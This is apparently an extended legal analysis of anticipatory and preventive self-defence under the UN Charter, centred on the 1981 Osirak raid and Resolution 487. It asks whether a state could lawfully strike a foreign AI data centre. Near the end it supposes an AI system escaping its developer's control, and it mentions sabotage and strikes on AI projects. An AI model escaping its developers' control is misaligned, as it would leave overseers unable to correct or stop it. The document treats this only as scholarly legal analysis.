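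The classification matters to a government that wants to rely on both necessity and self-defence. It might cite the *Caroline* to show both that a state may act before an attack and that necessity can excuse a raid on the territory of a blameless neighbour. It could have done so in 1837, because no general rule prohibited war and the two terms served much the same legal purpose. The International Law Commission therefore added that the law on force had "a quite different basis" at the time. Under the Charter, the two terms no longer serve the same purpose.

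A government that combines self-defence with necessity relies on self-defence for permission to use force, but drops the requirement of an attacker because necessity doesn't include one. Neither doctrine supports the result. The German chancellor combined them in 1914 when he said "we are in a state of self-defence" and then "necessity knows no law", although Belgium had attacked nobody.

A state may still plead self-defence and necessity in the alternative, provided that it proves each one separately. It could argue that its strike was lawful self-defence and that, if the court disagrees, necessity should excuse it. But the necessity plea would face all the difficulties with excusing force that the *Caroline* precedent seemed to avoid.

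### Three readings of Article 51

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The article does not mention attacks that have yet to occur, and lawyers have disagreed since 1945 about whether the right covers them.

On the strictest reading of Article 51, a state may use force only once an armed attack has occurred. The wording seems to support this, and it is hard to see why the drafters would have mentioned an armed attack if states could also act on other occasions. When colleagues in the American delegation asked about the restriction in May 1945, the delegate Harold Stassen answered that it was intentional, because they did not want states to exercise the right of self-defence before an attack. The British scholar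 Ian Brownlie defended this reading in the 1960s. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, has insisted that Article 51 is restrictive and that nobody should reinterpret it. China took a similar position in 2005 and added that the Security Council should decide whether an urgent threat exists.

Even under the strict reading, a state may use force before anyone is hurt, because an attack can begin before it does any harm. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who rejected anticipatory self-defence, gave the example of the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor in 1941. In his view, the United States could lawfully have sunk it at sea, because Japan had already committed itself to the attack. He called this "interceptive" self-defence. It covers many of the cases cited to make the strict reading look absurd, such as a missile already in flight.

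Other lawyers think a state may also act against an attack that is imminent but has not begun. They rely on the word "inherent", which suggests that the Charter preserved an older right, and they cite the *Caroline* correspondence to show that this right included anticipatory action. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge in the *Nicaragua* case, supported this reading in his dissent. Karnavas, in *The Israeli Strike on Iran*, quotes him as saying that Article 51 did not "eliminate the right of self-defence under customary international law". The United States, Britain and Australia all hold that a state may use force before an imminent attack occurs.

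The broadest reading would also allow preventive self-defence, meaning force against a threat that may develop later. The best-known official statement of this view came from President George W. Bush's administration in 2002. Few governments have endorsed it, and even scholars who would like the law to move in this direction tend to admit that it has not.

Preventive self-defence is hard to justify because a state facing an attack in eight years' time can hardly say that force is its last resort today. Grimal and Pollard's *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022) makes the unusual proposal that an advanced AI system with a physical body, such as a military robot, might calculate every move between now and the attack, as a chess engine does. It could then determine whether force would be the last resort when the attack came, and act early if that would cause less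 harm. Grimal and Pollard acknowledge that international law does not generally permit such action. Their analogy is also weak, because a chess engine has complete information about the pieces and rules, whereas governments hide their plans and change their minds.

These disagreements are harder to follow because writers define the terms differently. Karnavas uses "pre-emptive" for action against a serious threat that is not immediate. Others use the same word for action against an imminent attack, and Green uses "preventative" for any force used before an attack starts. A government that calls its strike pre-emptive could therefore be claiming a right to act against an imminent attack or against a threat that is not immediate.

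The International Court of Justice has never settled whether a state may use force before it is attacked. In the *Nicaragua* case, both sides relied only on attacks that had allegedly occurred, so the Court expressed no view on a response to an imminent attack (1986 judgment, para. 194). In *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), the Court again noted that nobody had raised the issue of an anticipated attack, but it added that Article 51 does not let a state use force beyond the article's strict limits to protect "perceived security interests". That remark counts against preventive self-defence, but it does not rule out a right to respond to an imminent attack. Karnavas therefore goes too far in writing that the Court has rejected pre-emptive self-defence as a general principle.

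### From the Iraq war to the British attorney general

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made this academic argument a political one. In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, the Bush administration accepted that lawyers had usually required an imminent threat, "most often a visible mobilization" of forces preparing to attack. It argued that the concept of an imminent threat had to adapt because terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction would give no such warning. It also argued that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

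This goes well beyond Webster, who thought force was justified when there was no time left for anything else. The administration argued that the greater the danger, the less certain a state needed to be about when, and perhaps whether, it would arrive. Yet when the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, a case for which the new doctrine seemed designed, it relied mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions in its formal letter to the Council. Britain and Australia relied only on those resolutions.

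The doctrine still alarmed other states. In *When is it right to fight*, the former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans identified two objections to it. The first was that the claimed right covered threats that were neither actual nor imminent, and the second was that the country using force remained "in effect, the sole judge" of whether there was any real threat. The second objection would remain even if everyone agreed that some preventive strikes were wise.

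Evans also sat on a panel that Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, appointed to review the rules. Its other members included Brent Scowcroft, a former American national security adviser, and Qian Qichen, a former Chinese foreign minister. In the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), the panel accepted that a threatened state may use force if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. It then considered threats that are real but not imminent, such as a state acquiring the ability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent.

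The panel concluded that in such cases a state with good evidence should take it to the Security Council. If the Council declines to authorise force, there will by definition be time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and then to return to the military option. The panel thought unilateral preventive action too dangerous to the general order, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". This is the best short argument against preventive self-defence, but it assumes that the military option will still exist when the state returns to it, and the case for acting at the last chance depends on situations in which that option will be gone.

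Annan endorsed the panel's view in 2005 and said that Article 51 fully covered imminent threats. Many governments rejected even this view. The leaders who met at the UN that September could agree only that the Charter's existing provisions were sufficient. Both sides could accept that wording because it left the meaning of those provisions open.

Daniel Bethlehem, a former principal legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, made the next attempt to define imminence. In 2012 he published sixteen principles on self-defence against armed groups, based partly on his discussions with lawyers from several governments. Under the eighth, a state decides whether an attack is imminent by considering all the circumstances. These include the nature and immediacy of the threat, the probability of an attack, whether it would be part of a continuing pattern of armed activity, how much harm it would cause,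 and whether the state will have another opportunity to stop it with less harm to bystanders. The state need not know where the attack will happen or exactly what form it will take, as long as it has a reasonable and objective basis for thinking an attack is imminent.

Jeremy Wright, the British attorney general, adopted these factors as government policy in a speech in January 2017, and his Australian counterpart followed three months later. Wright was mostly defending strikes on terrorists who were planning attacks on Britain from abroad. He also repeated Britain's long-standing position that a state may not use force against a more remote threat. Britain has loosened its definition of imminence while continuing to reject preventive self-defence, and the two positions may conflict.

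### Imminence as the last chance to act

Bethlehem's factor about other opportunities reflects an idea that the American military lawyer Michael Schmitt had put forward in 2003. He thinks an attack can be imminent even if it is not close in time, if the defender has reached its last chance to stop it. He sets out three conditions in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). The adversary must have irrevocably committed itself to an attack, it must be able to carry it out, and the defender must be in "the last possible window of opportunity" to defend itself effectively. If any condition is not met, he regards the action as preventive, and unlawful without the Security Council's authority.

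Suppose a government learns that an armed group has decided to blow up a crowded station some time next month. The bombers will spend tonight at a known farmhouse in another country, which will not arrest them, then scatter to places where nobody can find them. If force is lawful only when an attack is close in time, the government must wait until next month, when it will be unable to act. Schmitt would allow it to strike tonight. He keeps the purpose of Webster's test, which was to confine force to cases where nothing else would work, but drops the assumption that such cases arise only in the last few minutes before an attack.

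American officials have used similar reasoning. In a 2012 speech defending the killing of terrorism suspects abroad, Attorney General Eric Holder said that imminence included the "relevant window of opportunity to act". He did not think the president had to wait for the final stage of planning, when the time and place of an attack become clear, because by then it might be too late to prevent it.

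Karnavas accepts that a nuclear capability "months or a year away" is not imminent by classical standards, but he thinks the law should also consider whether a threat can be undone once it exists. A government that responds too late to troops massing at its border may lose some territory and later recover it, while a small country that responds too late to a nuclear weapon might lose everything. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to act early against an attack that is coming, but a much weaker reason to believe that one is coming. Several states already have nuclear weapons that nobody can now take from them, and this does not give their neighbours a right to bomb them.

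Schmitt's basic test and the International Court of Justice's judgment in the Danube case both allow a state to act against a distant danger, but only if there is almost no doubt that the danger will arrive. Schmitt requires an attack that is "almost certainly going to occur", and the Court remarked that a distant peril may count as imminent if it is "certain and inevitable". Bethlehem's list is more flexible because its factors include the scale of the harm. A state could use it to argue that acting against a catastrophic attack requires less certainty than acting against a small one, which would be hard to argue from the Danube judgment.

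### Preventive war under another name?

The main objection is that a closing window shows the defender is running out of time to act, but is very little evidence that the other state will attack. Suppose a state is building missiles and will move them next month into a mountain that no bomb can reach. Its neighbour has a last chance to destroy them. But if nobody has decided to fire the missiles, the neighbour has no attack to anticipate, only a change in the balance of power. If it strikes because its position will be worse later, it is starting what has always been called a preventive war.

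Both sides can also use this reasoning. If the neighbour may strike before the missiles go underground, the state that owns them has a reason to fire them first. Each state could then accurately say that the other's preparations had left it one last chance to act, so a rule meant to limit force would give both a legal reason to strike sooner.

Weak states would also reach their last chance to act sooner than strong ones, since a country with long-range bombers can wait longer than one without them. Under this test, the same missiles could justify an attack by one neighbour but not by another.

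Schmitt answers by requiring that the attacker be irrevocably committed to an attack. The missile builder has made no such commitment, so the neighbour fails the test however little time it has left to act. Applied strictly, the test is different from preventive self-defence and comes close to Dinstein's example of the fleet at sea. Even Dinstein's opponents would have trouble calling a strike on that fleet preventive war.

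The test is hard to apply because few governments can prove what another government has irrevocably decided, and its defenders tend to relax it for the gravest threats. Schmitt argues that leaders who have repeatedly threatened to destroy a country should bear the risk that it takes them at their word. He would give states more leeway when a mistake could end their existence. He would also count a capability that the adversary is likely to acquire soon, if the adversary could then put the weapon beyond reach. When he applied this adjusted test to Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025, he found respectable arguments on both sides.

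Each adjustment is understandable on its own, but together they would allow a state to attack a country that had no weapon yet and had not decided to use one, on the basis of its leaders' speeches and a forecast of what it would soon build. That is very close to the panel's example of a threat that is *not* imminent. A test that does not distinguish between the two cases no longer rules out preventive war, as it was supposed to.

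The American campaign against terrorists shows how the standard can weaken. In a Department of Justice paper leaked in 2013, officials wrote that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. They reasoned that al-Qaeda's leaders were continually planning attacks, so the threat from them was always imminent. Gabor Rona and Raha Wala of Human Rights First objected to Bethlehem's principles in *No Thank You to a Radical Rewrite of the Jus ad Bellum* (2013). Jus ad bellum is the law on resorting to force.

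Those cases at least involved a pattern of attacks. Al-Qaeda had attacked the United States repeatedly and had said it would do so again, which is why Bethlehem listed a continuing pattern of armed activity among his factors. The argument is much harder to apply to a state that has never attacked the one that fears it. Without an earlier attack, the acting state has to establish the other government's intention from its words and preparations alone, and preparations for war often look like preparations for defence.

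The last-chance reading is most persuasive when a government can prove that its adversary has decided to attack and only the date is uncertain. With that proof, it could expect support from Britain, Australia and the United States, though not from states that read Article 51 strictly. If it could prove only that its own opportunity to act was about to disappear, it would be relying on the Bush administration's 2002 doctrine. The UN panel rejected that doctrine, and Britain has never accepted it, despite interpreting imminence flexibly.

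## Why did the Security Council condemn the Osirak strike?

On 7 June 1981, Israeli fighter jets destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Iraq had bought the reactor from France and had not yet started it up. Israel said it had acted in self-defence, to stop Iraq from building atomic bombs. Twelve days later, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted to condemn the strike. The raid is probably the closest precedent for a strike on a data centre, because a state openly destroyed a building abroad to keep another state from acquiring a dangerous technology.

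The raid killed four people, including a French technician, and wrecked a reactor worth $275 million. Ruys (2018), in *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*, calls it the first time a country had openly attacked another's nuclear facilities. Earlier attacks on the Iraqi programme had been less open. In April 1979 an explosion in France destroyed the core intended for the reactor, and some people suspected the Israeli secret service. In June 1980 an assassin killed an Egyptian technician from the programme in Paris. That September two planes with Iranian markings attacked Iraq's nuclear installations without success, and some speculated that Israel had sent them too. Of all these attacks, only the open raid forced a government to defend itself in public. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect attacks on AI projects to escalate in a similar way, from covert sabotage to physical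 strikes.

### A reactor under inspection

Iraq had been a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since it took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts nuclear material to military use. Israel had not joined the treaty, and many governments believed it had secretly built nuclear weapons.

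Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, described the inspections to the Council on 19 June (UN Security Council, *2288th Meeting*, 1981). Osirak was a 40-megawatt research reactor that ran on uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which is also suitable for weapons. About 12 kilograms of this fuel had arrived in June 1980. Inspectors last checked it in January 1981 and found nothing missing. They had planned another visit for early June, but the IAEA postponed it because of meetings in Vienna.

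Eklund saw two ways Iraq could have misused such a reactor. It could have taken out the fuel and extracted the enriched uranium, but inspectors counted and identified the fuel elements to detect dummies. It could also have surrounded the core with natural or depleted uranium, both of which it stored at the site, and some of that uranium would have turned into plutonium. This might have produced 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, which the Agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb. However, the layer of uranium would have been so large that an inspector would have seen it.

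Israel claimed to have destroyed a laboratory that inspectors had missed, 40 metres below the reactor, and later corrected the depth to four metres. Eklund replied that his inspectors knew the space well. It held the machinery for the control rods, and its ceiling of concrete and steel blocked so much radiation that nobody could have made plutonium there.

Inspectors returned to Tuwaitha after the raid but could not approach a damaged storage building because of suspected unexploded bombs. For the time being, they could check less than before the attack.

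### Israel's argument

Israel thought a determined government could easily get round these inspections. Inspectors announced routine visits in advance, Iraqi officials accompanied the inspectors, and Iraq could block a visit for a time. Israel also asked why Iraq, with so much oil, needed nuclear energy, and why it had refused a French offer of fuel that was unsuitable for weapons. Iraq considered itself at war with Israel and denied Israel's right to exist. Israel also quoted Saddam Hussein as saying that the reactor was directed against Israel, but Ruys notes that the quotation turned out to be taken out of context.

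Israel argued that it had to strike before the reactor started, because bombing a running reactor would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad and harmed tens of thousands of people. Experts disagreed about how great that danger was. By Israel's own estimate, Iraq could not have had a bomb before 1985, about four years after the last chance to strike without fallout.

Israel relied on Article 51 of the UN Charter and on the Caroline correspondence. Its representative, Yehuda Blum, argued that the idea of an armed attack had to account for the speed and power of nuclear weapons, and that no state had to wait for a first strike that might destroy it. He quoted Sir Humphrey Waldock, the president of the International Court of Justice, who had written that making a state wait for such an attack would be a travesty of the Charter's purposes.

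An Iraqi delegate then read the whole passage aloud. Blum had left out a sentence in which Waldock required an attack to be "imminent within the strict doctrine of the Caroline". Waldock had also written that a threatened state must first refer the danger to the United Nations, and may act alone only if its response is obstructed, late or inadequate. Israel had met neither condition, so the full quotation supported Iraq.

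Israel did not plead necessity, so the Council did not have to decide whether necessity can excuse a small use of force, a question Roberto Ago and the International Law Commission had left open the year before. But Britain came close to rejecting such a plea when it told the Council that the raid could not be justified as a forcible measure of "self-protection" either.

### Why other governments objected

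The Council met nine times between 12 and 19 June, and more than thirty states from outside the Council attended. According to Ruys, every state that spoke condemned the raid. But they gave different reasons, which matter more for later cases than the vote does.

Some governments thought the strike was unlawful simply because Iraq had not attacked. Under this view, a strike is unlawful even when an attack is a day away. Spain argued, in the United Nations record of the 2282nd meeting, that Article 51 limits self-defence to cases of armed attack, and that a right of preventive action could let a state set itself up as "judge, party and policeman". Uganda and Mexico also relied on the absence of an armed attack.

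Others objected that no attack was imminent. The British representative, Sir Anthony Parsons, said that Israel had not been responding to an armed attack and that there had been "no instant or overwhelming necessity", which echoes Webster's letter. Sierra Leone called self-defence untenable where no armed attack "has taken place or is imminent", and Niger complained that nobody had proved that an attack was imminent. A government that takes this position can condemn the Osirak raid and still reserve the right to strike first when an attack is imminent.

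Several states faulted Israel for not trying peaceful means first. Japan thought that if Israel distrusted Iraq despite the inspections, it should have sought a peaceful settlement, for example by taking the matter to the IAEA. The Philippines and Sierra Leone made similar points. This objection concerns what Israel did before the raid, so it would apply even if the danger had been imminent.

The inspections gave states another reason to condemn the strike. Britain, Spain and Japan all relied on Eklund's assurance that Iraq had complied, and Britain did not believe that Iraq could make the material for a weapon. France had sold Iraq the reactor and so was hardly neutral, but its delegate made the sensible technical argument that a country that wanted a bomb would buy centrifuges or build a different kind of reactor. Eklund concluded that Israel had also attacked the inspection system, because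 a country outside the treaty had evidently not trusted his inspectors' findings and had bombed the site.

Ireland made the most careful argument about precedent at the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981). Its representative, Noel Dorr, said Israel had asserted, despite evidence to the contrary, that Iraq would secretly build a bomb within three to five years. Israel had also asserted that Iraq would use the bomb, and had concluded that it could strike at once. Dorr doubted that Iraq would use a bomb that would also kill Arabs in the West Bank, Jordan and Lebanon. But he said that even if both assertions were true, Israel was claiming a right of self-defence against "all possible future dangers, subjectively assessed".

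He also asked whether Iraq could now strike Israel, which many people thought already had nuclear weapons. He said this argument was "not easy to refute" if one accepted Israel's reasoning. Dorr recalled at least three other occasions since 1945 when a country must have been strongly tempted to attack a rival that was about to acquire nuclear weapons, but had resisted.

### How could the United States vote in favour?

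The American representative, Jeane Kirkpatrick, condemned the raid but spent much of her speech on Israel's reasons for it. She quoted President Reagan's view that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". She objected to the raid because Israel had not exhausted diplomatic means.

After the vote she specified that the American judgement that Israel had violated the Charter was "based on the conviction that Israel failed to exhaust peaceful means". She added that the United States still opposed the IAEA governing board's resolution of 12 June, which called the attack unjustified, and that any question of redress depended on the full legal context in the region.

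The United States could vote for the resolution because the text condemned the strike without giving legal reasons. Council members vote on the wording and may each explain their own reasons, as judges do when they agree on a result but write separate opinions. If the draft had declared that self-defence always requires a prior armed attack, the United States would have had good reason to veto it.

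Kirkpatrick's reason for condemning the strike was the most permissive, because it is compatible with the view that a state may destroy a reactor years before a bomb exists if it has tried diplomacy first. She did not claim such a right, and nothing in her speech suggests that Washington wanted others to have it. Still, a government that wanted to strike a data centre after failed negotiations would quote her rather than Dorr.

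### The seven paragraphs of Resolution 487

The preamble to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* mostly deals with inspections. The Council noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and that Israel had not joined. It also noted that Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and that the IAEA had testified that these were applied satisfactorily. It then quoted the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. It did not mention Article 51, self-defence or imminence, although the delegates had spent a week arguing about them.

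In paragraph 1 the Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and international norms. In paragraph 2 it called on Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats of them. Israel had claimed a right to do the same again, so the Council was also rejecting a standing policy of prevention, and MAIM is such a policy.

In paragraph 3 the Council described the attack as a serious threat to the entire IAEA safeguards regime. In paragraph 4 it recognised the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states to set up programmes of "technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes, to develop their economy and industry according to their present and future needs. The programmes must be consistent with the accepted aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, so the right does not include building a bomb.

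In paragraph 5 the Council called on Israel urgently to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The request was unusual because Israel had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Ireland had acknowledged in the debate that Israel was entitled to stay out. But it gave some practical effect to Dorr's question about Israel's own weapons, since a state that bombs a reactor because it might be military can expect questions about its own nuclear facilities.

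Iraq was entitled under paragraph 6 to "appropriate redress" for the destruction, for which Israel had acknowledged responsibility. The Council did not set an amount or a procedure. It asked the Secretary-General in paragraph 7 to keep it informed.

The Council imposed no sanctions, although Uganda, East Germany and the Soviet Union all wanted measures under Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows the Council to order states to cut off trade or arms. Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoun Hammadi, blamed the American veto. He was probably right, because Kirkpatrick had warned that her government would approve nothing that harmed Israel's basic interests or was "unfairly punitive". Ireland, which was ready to condemn the raid, had also doubted that mandatory sanctions were wise. Uganda had also wanted the Council to call the raid an act of aggression, but the word "aggression" does not appear in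 the resolution.

Blum rejected the text and told the Council that Israel would treat it with "the respect it deserves". United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* records that by November the General Assembly had noted Israel's failure to comply.

On 13 November the Assembly adopted its own resolution by 109 votes to 2, with Israel and the United States against and 34 states abstaining. The Assembly repeated the Council's findings but called the raid aggression, asked all states to stop supplying Israel with arms, and asked the Council to take enforcement action. It cannot order either measure, and the Council didn't act on the request. Both bodies had condemned the raid, but Israel had lost little except credibility. A government planning a strike on a data centre might conclude that it could accept the same outcome, at least if it or an ally had a veto.

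### What does the condemnation prove?

Hardly any lawyers think the raid was lawful. D'Amato (1983), in *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*, was one of the few to question that conclusion. He rejected the self-defence plea but argued that so limited a raid falls outside Article 2(4). Ruys, like most lawyers, does not accept that argument.

Yoram Dinstein, who believed that the Charter rules out anticipatory self-defence, defended the raid by arguing that Israel and Iraq had been at war since 1948. Most states worried about AI could not use this argument, because they are not at war with the country they fear. The argument was also weak in 1981, because the Charter does not recognise a dormant state of war as a reason to use force, and Israel did not rely on one.

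The more useful dispute is over what the condemnation implies for other cases. Some writers have cited the raid as a precedent for anticipatory self-defence, which is hard to understand because no state supported the raid. The opposite reading, that states rejected any use of force before an armed attack, fits the statements of Spain and Mexico but not those of Britain, Sierra Leone and Niger.

States may also have been rejecting only Israel's evidence, in which case a government with better proof of a weapons programme might have got a different answer. Ruys calls this account incomplete, because Israel had openly asked for a wider right of self-defence for the nuclear age and many states refused to accept one. Dorr's speech supports Ruys, because Dorr assumed for the sake of argument that Israel's predictions were right and still rejected its claim. In the General Assembly, the European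 Community likewise refused to read Article 51 as allowing a strike on what a state "alleges" to be a hostile neighbour's weapons programme.

Ruys concludes that states categorically rejected preventive self-defence but were divided on whether a state may respond to an imminent attack. That seems right, although "categorically" is a little strong for the United States, which explained its vote without mentioning imminence.

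Two scholars who were more sympathetic to Israel help to show where its claim failed. Matt Nydell accepted that Israel credibly believed Iraq wanted nuclear weapons, and thought Israel had no reasonable hope of preventing this peacefully. He still found the raid unlawful, because its purpose was to stop Iraq from gaining political and military power in future, not to stop an attack. Neil Kaplan conceded that no surprise nuclear attack was imminent, but argued that such an attack could have ended Israel's existence, so the danger was grave enough to justify a raid limited to the reactor. His argument in effect allows a grave enough harm to justify force before it is imminent, and almost nothing in the 1981 debates supports that.

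### Did the strike delay an Iraqi bomb?

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Some scholars took this as proof that Israel had been right. Others argued that the raid had strengthened Arab states' desire for nuclear weapons, and so helped create the danger it was supposed to remove.

The discovery shows that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb by the end of the 1980s, but not that he had a programme to build one at Osirak in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer examined this question using new Iraqi sources in *International Security* in 2011. She found that the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs and that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and technically harder route, but ten years later, despite great inefficiency,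 Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

Iraq might have started a weapons programme even without the raid, especially during its long war with Iran. But the case gives reason to doubt that one strike will end a project. That doubt also weakens a legal defence, because a state that claims its force was necessary has to explain how that force would avert the danger.

The secret programme also revealed a weakness in the inspections that states had confidently relied on. Eklund had told the Council that the Agency's safeguards covered about 98 per cent of the facilities outside the nuclear-weapon states "of which the Agency was aware". During the 1980s inspectors kept visiting Iraq's declared sites but did not detect the weapons work elsewhere. Israel had therefore been right that a determined government could deceive inspectors, although nobody has shown that Iraq was doing so at Osirak.

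### Would the same objections apply to a data centre?

The largest difference between the Osirak strike and a strike on a data centre is that no international body inspects AI training. In 1981 Israel's critics could cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had checked Iraq's reactor fuel and found none missing. Critics of a state that bombed a data centre would have no such inspection to cite, and the Council could not accuse the state of damaging a safeguards regime, because AI training has none.

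The absence of inspectors may hurt the acting state, which has to prove its case and would have only its own intelligence to show other governments. A neutral report that a developer had ignored dangerous test results would be more persuasive to the Council than satellite photographs. The acting state would also be in a better position if it had proposed inspections and the target state had refused them. Iraq, by contrast, had accepted every inspection the treaty required.

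AI training would also be harder to inspect than a reactor. A layer of uranium around a reactor core is large and has an obvious purpose. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre and measure its electricity use, but neither would show whether the system in training was dangerous. To judge that, the inspector would need access to the system itself, the developer's test results and probably some of the developer's trade secrets. So even if an agency existed to inspect data centres, a clean report from it would reassure a worried neighbour less than Eklund's report should have reassured Israel.

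The objection about peaceful means also applies differently to AI training. Japan could name an agency to which Israel should have taken its suspicions, but a state worried about a training run has no specialised agency to complain to. It could still complain to the target government, the developer and the Security Council. Kirkpatrick spoke of diplomatic means in general, which require no special institution. A state that had spent months trying them without success would have answered the only objection on which the United States based its vote, but not Britain's.

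A dangerous training run might be much closer to causing harm than Osirak was, since a run takes weeks or months and Israel feared a bomb in 1985 at the earliest. But the states that objected in 1981 also objected because Iraq had not built a weapon or decided to use one, and a training run may be just as far from any decision to attack. Nydell's criticism applies directly to a great power that sabotages a rival's AI project because it fears how powerful the rival will become. William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, accepted this limit in 2003 while defending the invasion of Iraq. He wrote that it is not enough for a state to fear that another "might someday develop an ability and desire to attack it".

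Israel told the Council that it had to strike Osirak before the reactor started running, because destroying it afterwards would have risked fallout over a city. A state trying to stop dangerous AI training could make a stronger version of this argument, since a developer can copy a trained system to other computers within hours, and bombing the original data centre may then achieve nothing. But no Council member accepted Israel's argument as a substitute for an imminent attack.

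The states that insisted self-defence requires an armed attack would most easily reject a self-defence claim for striking a data centre, because training a model is not an armed attack.

The precedent would be more dangerous for AI than it was for reactors, because there are far more data centres and far less agreement about which of them are dangerous. China told the Council that Israel's reasoning would let Israel bomb "any factory or nuclear reactor in any country" that it imagined to be working against it. China could make almost the same objection if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre. Dorr's question about whether Iraq could strike back would also be harder to answer, because the United States trains the same kind of system that it would be bombing. Any rule that justified its strike would equally justify a Chinese strike on an American data centre. The Council could also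 call on the attacking state to open its own data centres to inspection, a demand like the one in paragraph 5.

A research reactor has civilian uses, such as producing medical isotopes and training scientists, and a data centre may serve hospitals and banks while it trains a model. Paragraph 4's phrase "technological and nuclear development" is broad enough to cover AI, although the Council was plainly thinking about reactors. A target state could use it to claim the same right to develop its economy. The paragraph's one limit, the aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, has no equivalent for AI, because states have not agreed on which kinds of AI system nobody should build.

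The civilian and dangerous uses of an AI system are also harder to separate than those of a reactor. Iraq would have had to divert fuel or produce plutonium to turn its reactor to military use, and inspectors knew what to look for. A company doesn't need to divert anything, because the same model that helps chemists design medicines may also help someone design a poison.

The Council assumed in 1981 that a programme for peaceful purposes was safe, at least if inspectors could confirm the purpose. That was reasonable for Osirak, which could not have produced a bomb unless someone decided to make one. It is less reasonable for an AI system that might escape its developer's control, even if the developer wants only a useful product. A state that acted to stop the training could therefore accept that the target state's intentions were peaceful and still argue that the training was dangerous.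 Israel could not have made that argument about the reactor. But a claim of self-defence requires an attacker, and the acting state could not identify one if it conceded that nobody meant any harm.

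## Have later strikes weakened the Osirak precedent?

Attacks on nuclear programmes continued after 1981. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, the Stuxnet worm wrecked centrifuges in Iran a few years later, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran in 2025 and went to war with it in 2026. The Security Council condemned none of these attacks. A government that wanted to strike a data centre could argue that states have abandoned the view they took of Osirak. Whether that argument works depends on how a rule changes when states break it.

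### How can a breach change the law?

Because customary law depends on what states do and what they believe is lawful, a new custom often starts with a state doing something it had no right to do. In 1945 President Truman claimed the oil and minerals in the seabed off the American coast, far beyond US territorial waters. Other coastal states made similar claims, hardly anyone protested, and in 1958 governments wrote the right into a treaty. Truman's claim succeeded partly because any state with a coast could copy it. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), an article about the latest war on Iran, argues more generally that a state which breaks a rule to change it must offer a new rule that applies to everyone.

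The International Court of Justice does not readily accept such changes. In 1969 it required state practice to be "extensive and virtually uniform", and to include the states that the rule affects most. In the *Nicaragua* case it said that conduct that conflicts with a rule normally counts as a breach of it, not as the start of a new one. If a state defends its conduct by citing an exception that the rule already contains, it confirms the rule, even if the exception does not justify the conduct. A state that claims a new right may begin to change the law, but only if other states share its view in principle.

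The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that states' failure to react to a practice over time may show that they accept it as lawful, provided that they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. But governments also stay silent because they do not know the facts, do not want to offend an ally, or are glad that someone else took the risk. Silence is most convincing as evidence of acceptance when a state has openly claimed a right and the states that would suffer from it have had time to object.

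Self-defence is harder to change than the law of the seabed because it is also in a treaty. Practice can change how states read the UN Charter, as it did with voting in the Security Council. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for most Council decisions, but states came to accept that an abstention does not block a resolution, and the Court upheld that reading in 1971. That took years of consistent practice by the whole membership. If the ban on force is a peremptory norm, as most lawyers believe, only a new norm of the same rank can modify it. A lawyer who favours wider self-defence could reply that the change would only clarify an existing exception to the ban. Even so, support from a few governments would not be enough to change the law.

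### Two attacks that nobody justified

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018. Syria complained to the United Nations that Israeli planes had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but said they had done no damage. It later cleared the site. In April 2008 the United States published evidence that the building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building, which Syria had never declared, had very likely been a reactor.

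Few states other than Syria and North Korea condemned the raid, and the Security Council adopted no resolution. Arab governments, which had led the criticism of Israel in 1981, said very little. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, did object that bombing first and asking questions later undermined the inspection system.

The muted response to Israel's raid on Syria's reactor is poor evidence that governments had changed their minds since Osirak and thought Israel had a right to bomb it. For seven months most of them did not know what Israel had hit, and Israel gave them no legal argument to accept or reject. Syria had the best reason to protest, but a louder protest would have drawn attention to a reactor it was hiding. The response is good evidence only that few governments regretted the loss of the reactor. Michael Schmitt, writing for the Lieber Institute, places the raid under the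 "Begin Doctrine", Israel's claimed right to stop regional adversaries from acquiring nuclear weapons. That policy differs greatly from Truman's claim because it covers only one country and its enemies.

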